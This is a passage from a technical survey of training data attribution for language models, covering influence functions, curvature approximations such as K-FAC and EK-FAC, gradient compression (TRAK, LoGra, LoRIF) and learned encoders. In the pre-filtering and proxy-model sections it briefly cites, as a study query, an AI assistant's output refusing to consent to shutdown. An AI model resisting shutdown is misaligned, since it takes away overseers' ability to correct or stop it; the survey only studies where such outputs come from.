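Damping has a similar Bayesian interpretation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a distribution over parameters around their trained values. To leading order, its scores equal the damped influence function, and the damping corresponds to how tightly the distribution concentrates around those values.

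### The same data can give different models

Because training is partly random, the effect of removing one document varies from run to run and can be smaller than the differences between runs on identical data.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, used small image classifiers to test whether the effect of removing a training image could be distinguished from training noise. They trained each classifier ten times with the image and ten times without it, and used the last five checkpoints of every run. With 500 training images and varying starting parameters, the average p-value across pairs of training and test images was 0.69, so a typical effect was indistinguishable from chance. On an easier task with 150 training images, the average was 0.33, but it fell to 0.025 when the starting parameters were fixed and only the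 order of the data varied.

Some pairs showed a clear effect in every experiment, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. To reduce the noise, researchers often average influence scores over models trained with different random seeds, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that this improves attribution.

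*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means predicting how removing a document would change that distribution. Removal can change the spread of predictions as well as their average. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

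They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy, not that influence functions cannot predict its average effect. Suppose that removing a document lowers a query's log-probability by 0.01 on average, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 7,200 independent runs with the document and another 7,200 without it. With only one retrained model per document, the predicted and measured changes would be almost uncorrelated, even if the predicted averages were perfect.

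### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming convexity. Their starting point is unrolling, which means differentiating through the training steps themselves. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with the weight on document $z$. If each step uses all the data and has size $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

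where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. The document pushes the parameters at every step, and the curvature of the training loss pulls them back. If the Hessian and the gradient settle down, the push and the pull balance when $H r = -\nabla L(z,\theta)$. The solution is $r = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, the classical influence function.

Documents A and B show how long this can take. If their gradients and curvatures stay fixed and the step size is 0.01, A reaches its final score of 0.1 after one step. B's score is only 0.096 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred, and it eventually approaches 1. After ten steps the two are almost tied, as they are with damping 10. Bae and colleagues similarly compare damping to letting training respond for a limited number of steps.

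The general proof allows random batches and many minima. It shows that the unrolled response converges to the influence function plus a part that lies in directions of zero curvature and depends on the history of the run. This requires the step size to shrink at a suitable rate, the run to converge to a local minimum, and the document's gradient to have no component in the directions of zero curvature. If the run instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, the researchers expect the response to grow without limit.

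In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between influence functions and exact unrolling rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. But the networks were small, and the theorem describes what happens as training continues indefinitely. It also concerns the undamped Hessian at a minimum, so it doesn't directly justify using a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian for a language model whose training stopped early.

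The main remaining disagreement is whether the response stays bounded. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that it does. Schioppa and colleagues found that a small change in the loss can make two training runs diverge faster than linearly in the number of steps, even when both runs use the same random choices. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training. The two results are compatible if the response grows for a long time before it settles, but then the theorem does not describe a model whose training stops while the response is still growing.

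## How is the inverse Hessian approximated for billions of parameters?

The influence score for a language model contains the inverse of $G + \lambda I$, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. This inverse is impractical to compute directly, even for a single layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, one for each input-output pair. Its curvature block, the part of $G$ that covers those weights, has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill more than 1,000 terabytes. Inverting the block would take on the order of $10^{21}$ operations, and a large model can have hundreds of such blocks.

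Attribution, though, needs only the inverse multiplied by the query's gradient $g$,

$$v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1} g,$$

which has just one entry per parameter. Researchers either solve for $v$ step by step or replace $G$ with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert.

### LiSSA solves for one query at a time

LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used in 2017, keeps all the curvature in $G$ without ever storing the matrix. It starts from a guess $u_0$ and repeats

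$$u_j = u_{j-1} - \alpha\big[(\tilde G + \lambda I)\,u_{j-1} - g\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random batch of training documents. The bracket measures how far the current guess is from solving the equation. Standard software can multiply $\tilde G$ by a vector without building the matrix, for at least the cost of computing a gradient.

The step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes progress slow in the other directions. Document B's score rose slowly during unrolling for the same reason. With no damping, a step size of 0.01 and a starting guess of zero, a direction with curvature 1 needs about 460 iterations to come within 1% of its final value. A direction with curvature 0.01 needs about 46,000.

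Stopping early therefore changes the result systematically. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $J = 100$, the extra damping is 1, which halves document B's score. A researcher who stops early may not realise that the damping has changed.

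Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, and the whole procedure has to start again for each new query.

### K-FAC replaces each block with two small matrices

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) in 2015 to speed up training. It uses the fact that, for a language model's usual loss, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is the average of $gg^\top$ over gradients $g$ computed with real text as input but with the target next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.

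For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC makes two assumptions about these quantities:

- Gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. Every entry of $G$ that links two layers is then zero, so a program can invert each layer's block separately.
- Within a layer, the inputs $a$ are independent of the output gradients $\delta$. The average of their product is then the product of their averages.

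The block for one layer becomes

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million entries each. Multiplying out $A \otimes S$ would bring back the enormous block, but there is no need to, because

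$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V) = \mathrm{vec}\big(S^{-1} V A^{-1}\big).$$

Here $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as the weights, and $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks a matrix's columns into one vector. Inverting $A$ and $S$ takes about $10^{11}$ operations instead of $10^{21}$ and is done only once per model. Each query then needs two matrix multiplications per layer.

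The second assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a layer might have a single weight, with $a$ and $\delta$ each equal to 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$, whether or not the two halves overlap. The true curvature is 8 if $a$ and $\delta$ are nonzero on the same tokens and 0 if they are nonzero on different tokens.

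### EK-FAC measures the curvature again

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them. It begins by splitting both small matrices into directions (eigenvectors) and sizes (eigenvalues):

$$A = Q_A \Lambda_A Q_A^\top, \qquad S = Q_S \Lambda_S Q_S^\top.$$

Each direction in K-FAC's block combines one column of $Q_A$ with one column of $Q_S$, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC replaces that product with the average squared gradient along the same direction,

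$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_S^\top\, D\, Q_A\big)_{ij}^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the layer's gradient, again using tokens sampled from the model. This takes another pass through the data. In the example with one weight, EK-FAC gets the right answer in both cases.

To find the layer's part of $v$, a program rotates the query's gradient into these directions, divides each entry by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back:

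$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right]Q_A^\top,$$

with the division done entry by entry. Damping simply adds $\lambda$ to every measured curvature. EK-FAC can't correct the directions themselves, so it remains inaccurate where the true block's main directions don't split into an input part and an output part.

Transformers use each weight once per token, so the gradient for a document is a sum over its tokens. The curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens $T$ if the terms are independent and average zero, and in proportion to $T^2$ if they are identical. For the 512-token passages that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512, and real directions in weight space probably fall in between. The gradient along a direction related to grammar might vary independently from token to token, while the gradient along one related to the document's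 topic might not. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent but measured $\Lambda$ from whole-document gradients, so in a transformer, unlike in a simple network, the correction also adjusts for dependence between tokens.

They also limited the calculation to the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so their scores exclude any influence that passes through attention weights. Memory was still a problem because EK-FAC stores three numbers per weight for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. For their largest models, they had to divide each layer's matrices into smaller blocks.

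### Cheaper substitutes

One can average $gg^\top$ over gradients from the actual training text instead of sampling tokens from the model. The result is the empirical Fisher matrix, also called the gradient autocorrelation matrix. It is convenient because scoring the documents requires those gradients anyway, but it can differ from $G$.

Suppose a model's only parameter is the log-odds between two possible next tokens, and it gives one of them probability 0.9. The curvature in $G$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, whichever token comes next. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the likely token comes next and 0.81 if the unlikely one does. The empirical Fisher averages these squared gradients over many such predictions, so it equals 0.09 only if the likely token appears 90% of the time. It therefore matches $G$ when the model's probabilities match the data, but can be far off otherwise.

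The full-size empirical Fisher is as large as the block it replaces, so researchers usually compute it from compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues did this in TrackStar, the method they used to score a whole pretraining corpus.

DataInf, a method from 2023, also starts from the empirical Fisher but never stores it. Its authors designed it for low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each layer. With a rank of 8, the layer with 16.8 million weights gains only 65,536 trainable ones. DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

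$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac1N\sum_{i}\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{i}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\Big).$$

Each inverse on the right has a simple formula, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. But the swap introduces error. For example, with one parameter, a damping of 1 and squared gradients of 1 and 9, the correct inverse is $1/6 \approx 0.17$, while DataInf gives $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{10}\big) = 0.3$. The possible error grows with the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits small add-on matrices better than full layers.

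A diagonal approximation keeps each weight's own curvature and ignores how weights interact. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1, and the Hessian entry linking them is 0.9. The curvature is 1.9 when both weights increase equally, but only 0.1 when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The diagonal approximation gives 1 in both cases, so it underestimates influence along the second direction by a factor of ten.

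The identity drops curvature entirely, which leaves the plain dot product of the two gradients. Papers often call this GradSim.

| Method | Curvature it keeps | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | All of $G$, if it runs long enough | 16.8 million per query |
| K-FAC | Within each layer, assuming independence | 33.6 million |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions, with measured curvature | 50.3 million |
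| Empirical Fisher | Correlations between actual training gradients | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, or $k^2$ if each gradient is compressed to $k$ numbers |
| Diagonal | Each weight's own curvature | 16.8 million |
| Identity | None | 0 |

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. In 2023, they tested it against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) on small regression and image models and on a language model with 810 million parameters. For each query in the small experiments, they compared estimated and actual responses on 500 training examples. EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than the plain dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster for several queries because LiSSA had to start again for each one.

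The top documents retrieved with EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those retrieved with the dot product had no noticeable relationship to it.

A close match to the PBRF shows that EK-FAC solves the damped equation well, but not whether a more accurate solution predicts retraining better.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained small networks to classify 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits and compared five versions of the curvature, from most to least accurate: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each setting they retrained about 5,000 times, using 100 random halves of the data and 50 random seeds, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS.

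The next table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for an eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Simplification | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Full layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
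| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

These are shares of the fall, not LDS points, and the differences between methods shrank as training approached convergence. After 10 passes the exact Hessian did best, even though the classical formula is least justified when the network is that far from a minimum. Moving to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for 72% of the fall in LDS but only 3.5% of the error in the curvature. So a small error in the matrix can make the scores much worse, depending on which directions it affects.

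The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually caused the largest share of the curvature error, but across all the networks it caused only 18% to 46% of the fall in LDS. These results don't quite support the abstract's claim that K-FAC's eigenvalues account for most of the lost attribution quality. The experiments used no damping and no transformers, so the exact shares may not apply to language models.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests larger models and improves the solution instead of the matrix. Its method, ASTRA, runs LiSSA's iterations but uses EK-FAC to choose the size of each step in each direction:

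$$u_j = u_{j-1} - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G + \lambda I)\,u_{j-1} - g\big],$$

where $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation to $G$ and $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping. Starting from zero, with $\alpha = 1$ and equal damping, the first iteration gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later iterations correct it. If the true curvatures are 100 and 1 but EK-FAC estimates them as 80 and 2, seven iterations bring both entries of $v$ within 1%, compared with about 460 for LiSSA. In the paper's experiments, which used noisy batches and smaller steps, ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations.

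ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all of the settings, which included regression, image classification and a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. The LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to about 0.6. The largest gain was on an image classifier, where the averaged LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. But that classifier used convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, so language models have less to gain from this correction.

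The same experiments help explain why accuracy matters. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of $v$ substantially lowered the LDS in two image models. Much of the useful information was in the low-curvature directions. LiSSA converges last in those directions, and heavy damping suppresses them.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, measuring the share of the top ten sentences that contained the grammatical construction in question. With the same damping and gradient compression, the average was 55.9% for K-FAC and 56.1% for EK-FAC. In a smaller check, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. They decided the correction wasn't worth another pass through the data. This suggests that the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC matters less for some purposes, though it doesn't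 contradict the results on digits, since finding a construction is a different task from predicting the results of retraining.

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix can work about as well as more elaborate approximations. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews several studies in which it did. One found that the identity often ranks examples in the same order as true influence, and that errors in an approximate inverse can make the scores worse than using no curvature. Another traced concepts instead of particular outputs in models with about 7 billion parameters. Its version with identity matrices matched or beat EK-FAC and ran 20 times faster.

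Accurate curvature seems to help, but an approximate inverse isn't necessarily better than none. The gain depends on the model and the task. Nobody has repeated the comparison of all five curvature matrices on a large language model.

### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting a matrix

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the inverse Hessian. It samples many sets of parameters near the trained ones and checks whether the document's loss and the query's loss rise and fall together.

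The method starts from a probability distribution over parameters,

$$p_w(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on document $k$, $w_k$ is that document's weight, and $\gamma$ controls how closely the samples stay around the trained parameters $\theta^s$. Parameters that fit the training data well are more likely. Influence is now the change in the query's average value when a document's weight changes. Differentiating that average with respect to $w_i$ gives

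$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, f).$$

When the query is an output's log-probability, the score is $\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_q)$, where $L_q$ is the output's loss. A document scores highly if nearby models that predict it better also tend to predict the output better.

In the earlier example with two parameters, sampling gives the same scores as inverting the Hessian. With $\gamma = 0$, the samples have a variance of 0.01 in the direction where the curvature is 100, because moving away from the trained value quickly raises the loss there. In the direction where the curvature is 1, the variance is 1. Document A has a gradient of 10 along the first direction, so its covariance with the query is $10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.1$. Document B has a gradient of 1 along the second, so its covariance is $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$.

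Each sample comes from a modified training step that follows the gradient from a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards $\theta^s$ and adds random noise. The program then records the loss on every document and query, which requires only forward passes. The method works with any kind of layer, including attention, and can also compare individual tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

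The paper compared running times on the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. It scored 400 training passages against 18 queries, using 2,000 sampled sets of parameters. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used about as much GPU memory. Most of the speedup came from avoiding EK-FAC's one-off preparation, which used a million documents. The paper didn't check the accuracy of these scores by retraining.

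Sampling scales less well than EK-FAC to a whole corpus. Once its preparation is complete, EK-FAC needs one gradient per document, and many queries can share that gradient. Sampling needs 2,000 forward passes per document, which would be 2 billion for a million documents, so it suits detailed study of a small set better than a search through pretraining data.

Retraining tests gave mixed results. On a small image classifier, the sampling method's LDS was slightly higher than EK-FAC's with little data and slightly lower with more, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. The paper's claim of state-of-the-art accuracy depends on this experiment. The researchers also fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. On this model, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, compared with 0.198 for the identity matrix and 0.110 for the sampling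 method.

The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of sampling well from language models and predicts that better samplers will close it. That may be right, but so far the fastest method in the paper's scaling test is also the least accurate in its language model test. EK-FAC's lead over the identity was also small, and the standard deviations were above 0.1 for all three methods.

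## How can a query be compared with every document in a corpus?

Scoring every document in a corpus is the second computational obstacle, after the inverse Hessian. It requires the dot product of the query's vector $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ with each document's gradient, which contains one number for every model parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, one gradient takes 32 gigabytes. Storing gradients for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 12 exabytes, or 12 million terabytes.

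Recomputing the gradients for each query avoids storing them but requires another pass through the corpus. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that one such pass often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model.

### Searching without storing gradients

Query batching uses one pass through the corpus for many queries. The program computes a document's gradient, takes its dot product with every query's vector, and discards the gradient. All the query vectors have to stay in memory, and each is as large as the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated each layer's part of $v$ as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory. But researchers have to choose their queries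 in advance, because a new query needs a new pass.

Pre-filtering reduces the number of documents that need gradients. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 to pick the 10,000 training sequences with the most word overlap with a query, and computed gradients only for those. They estimated that for most queries they would need to search about 5 million unfiltered sequences, or about 500 times as many, to find ten as influential as the ten most influential filtered ones.

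But pre-filtering can miss documents that influence the output without sharing its words. When the query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, the top sequence in an unfiltered search with the 52-billion-parameter model came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew why they have to leave. It shares few words with the query, so a word filter could easily have dropped it. Filtering also makes queries harder to compare, since two queries may have different top documents only because the filter gave them different candidates. For most of their work, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences.

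### Compressing gradients by random projection

Random projection makes gradients small enough to store. It multiplies a gradient $g$ with $n$ entries by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, which leaves only $k$ numbers. If the entries of $P$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, then for any two gradients $g$ and $h$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pg)^\top(Ph)\big] = g^\top h.$$

Each row $r$ of $P$ contributes the product $(r^\top g)(r^\top h)$. Terms that combine different entries of $r$ average to zero, so the average contribution is $g^\top h/k$ per row, and these averages sum to $g^\top h$ over the $k$ rows.

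Each random projection gives a slightly different estimate of the dot product. For two perpendicular gradients of length one, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.03 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.004 with 65,536. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters $n$, so the method works even for billions of parameters. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) gives a precise guarantee of this kind.

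A large corpus needs more dimensions because some irrelevant documents will have unusually large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest among 365 million irrelevant documents will be nearly six times the typical error, or about 0.18 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.02 with 65,536. An error of 0.18 is enough to rank an irrelevant document above a relevant one whose true similarity is 0.1.

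Projection also shrinks the curvature matrix to $k \times k$, which makes it much easier to invert. The program can split the curvature correction between the query $q$ and the document $z$ because, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, the influence score is the dot product of $H^{-1/2}\nabla L(q)$ and $H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z)$. It can therefore store the corrected document gradients once and compare them with each new query's corrected gradient using only dot products.

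However, *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that a projection that preserves dot products may not preserve influence, because influence also involves an inverse. The earlier two-parameter example shows why. Suppose the projection adds the two entries of each gradient. Document A's (10, 0) becomes 10, document B's (0, 1) becomes 1, the query's (1, 1) becomes 2, and the curvatures of 100 and 1 become 101.

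| | Dot product | Projected dot product | Influence | Projected influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Document B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |

The projected dot products keep the correct ratio of ten to one, but the projected influence scores rank the wrong document first. The one remaining dimension mixes a direction of high curvature with one of low curvature, so the formula can no longer weight the two directions differently.

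### TRAK

Park and colleagues built their method, TRAK, on random projection. It has four steps:

1. Train several models, or take several checkpoints.
2. For each training example and query, compute the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct output. This quantity should be closer to linear in the parameters than the loss is.
3. Project each gradient to a short vector $\phi$.
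4. Compute the scores and average over the models.

For a single model, the score is

$$(1-p_z)\,\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all training examples. The factor $1-p_z$ gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well.

The projection matrix can be too large to store. For a model with 300 million parameters, projecting gradients to 1,024 dimensions would require a matrix of more than a terabyte, so TRAK's software generates it in blocks. The software still has to compute each full gradient before shrinking it. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on GPUs with 80 gigabytes.

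*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that, under its statistical assumptions, projecting gradients from $d$ to $k$ dimensions multiplies a training example's influence on itself by a factor of order $k/d$. The paper's upper limit on the example's influence on an unrelated example falls only with $\sqrt{k/d}$. A hundredfold compression could therefore reduce self-influence a hundredfold but influence on unrelated examples only tenfold. If $k$ is too small, TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from irrelevant ones.

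### Projecting each layer from both sides

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids both the huge matrix and the full gradient. Like K-FAC, it uses the fact that each token $t$ adds $\delta_t a_t^\top$, an output gradient times an input, to a layer's gradient. LoGra projects these two short vectors before multiplying them:

$$P_o\Big(\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top\Big)P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o\delta_t)(P_i a_t)^\top.$$

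The table shows the sizes for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs when LoGra keeps 64 dimensions on each side.

| Matrix | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Ordinary projection matrix | 4,096 × 16.8 million | 69 billion |
| $P_i$ and $P_o$ | 64 × 4,096 each | 524,288 in total |
| Projected gradient | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |

For a model with 8 billion parameters and gradients projected to about 4,000 dimensions, Choe and colleagues estimate that LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 128 terabytes for the ordinary method. LoGra adds three small layers beside each existing one. The outer two hold $P_i$ and $P_o$, and the middle one contains only zeros, so the model's output stays the same. The middle layer's gradient is exactly the projected gradient.

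This saving makes the projection noisier. For single tokens, the dot product of two gradients is $(a^\top a')(\delta^\top\delta')$, and each factor is now computed in only 64 dimensions. If the inputs are perpendicular unit vectors and the output gradients are identical unit vectors, the true dot product is 0. LoGra's typical error is then about 0.125, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 dimensions. Adding up many tokens and layers should average out some of this error.

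Chang and colleagues' TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection and also corrects for gradient length and task format. It groups the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers into eight blocks and separates the attention weights from the other weights in each block, which makes 16 groups. Each group gets 64 × 64 dimensions, so TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers per passage. The index for the whole corpus is 87 terabytes, about 1/120,000 the size of the full gradients.

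### How much accuracy does compression lose?

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using about 233,000 training examples. To store more dimensions in the same space, LoRIF also approximates each projected gradient, a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix, as the product of two thin matrices of rank $c$. This takes $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers, so a 64 × 64 matrix shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128 when $c = 1$.

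LoRIF also simplifies the curvature matrix by keeping only the $r$ directions with the highest curvature. It treats the curvature in all other directions as zero, so only the damping $\lambda$ remains there. Memory use then grows with $r$ times the number of dimensions instead of with the number of dimensions squared.

| Method | Dimensions kept per layer | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
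| EK-FAC | All | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |

The times exclude preparing the index. LoGra's LDS falls by more than half from its largest index to its smallest. LoRIF roughly matches the LDS of LoGra's two smaller indexes with about a ninth of the storage. Reading gradients from disk took 96% of LoGra's time in one test, so smaller files also make the search faster.

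Compression seems to harm scores much less when they ignore curvature. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, computed cosine similarities between gradients before and after projection, using only the small matrices that low-rank fine-tuning adds to a model. The two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.955 with 8,192 dimensions and 0.974 with 65,536. But ignoring curvature can make scores much less accurate. In Li and colleagues' test, plain dot products had an LDS of only 0.058, while LoGra had 0.312 with the same 575 GiB of storage.

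Larger models probably need more dimensions. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's results were leveling off at 65,536 dimensions for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. They did not test more dimensions because of memory limits, so their results may understate what the method can do.

Li and colleagues also tested LoRIF on Apertus-70B with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF's tail-patch score was 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra, and its index was about a quarter smaller. But LoRIF still needs a gradient for every document, and nobody has yet tested it on a full pretraining corpus.

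### Using a small model as a proxy

Scoring documents with a smaller model makes every gradient shorter and faster to compute. This works only if the same data affects the smaller and larger models in similar ways.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated strongly with those of a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. A 40-million-parameter model was less reliable on two question-answering tests.

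These experiments compared whole datasets, which differ far more than two versions of a corpus with one document changed. The researchers tested attribution itself only on image classifiers, using TRAK. On ImageNet, the LDS fell from 0.21 to 0.19 at worst, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target model. For language models, they tested a related use, choosing pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. Proxies trained with a quarter of its compute already chose less useful data, though it was still much more useful than a random selection.

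A small proxy model could miss the documents that matter most to a large model, particularly for abstract behaviour. Grosse and colleagues found that, for the shutdown query, the top 20 sequences for their 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top sequences for their 52-billion-parameter model were related to the query by theme.

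### Training a text encoder to predict the scores

A text encoder turns a document into a short vector without computing gradients. Ordinary encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, but researchers can also train an encoder to predict influence.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters about 10,000 times, each time on 1,000 examples, and measured its loss on other examples. They used these results to train an encoder, AirRep, to predict which of two training sets would give the lower loss.

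AirRep averaged an LDS of 0.262 when tested against retraining on four datasets not used to train it, compared with 0.185 for LoGra. It also needed 48 times less storage and was about 80 times faster. On a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, AirRep scored 0.461 and LoGra 0.268, but on Tulu, a mixture of instruction data, they scored 0.151 and 0.149. All of these tests involved fine-tuning.

Influcoder, from Kachler and colleagues, learns from gradients instead of retraining. Its encoder is trained to reproduce the cosine similarities between gradients in a target model, with no correction for curvature. This takes much less compute than training AirRep, but the encoder also reproduces any errors in those similarities. In a test against the gradient rankings of a 4-billion-parameter model, Influcoder was 35 times faster than LoGra.

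The method was also tested on two practical tasks with a different target model. The first was to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000 conversations. The method scored 0.646 on a measure where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.659 of a gradient-based method and well above BM25's 0.292. The second was to find examples that stated invented facts. The method recovered 46% of them in its top 50 results, compared with 50% for the gradient-based method.

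Influcoder works poorly on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. After it was trained on instruction data, its rank correlation with the gradient scores was 0.60 on similar data but 0.06 on web pages. Researchers would have to train it on examples from a pretraining corpus before using it to search one.

### Many queries or few

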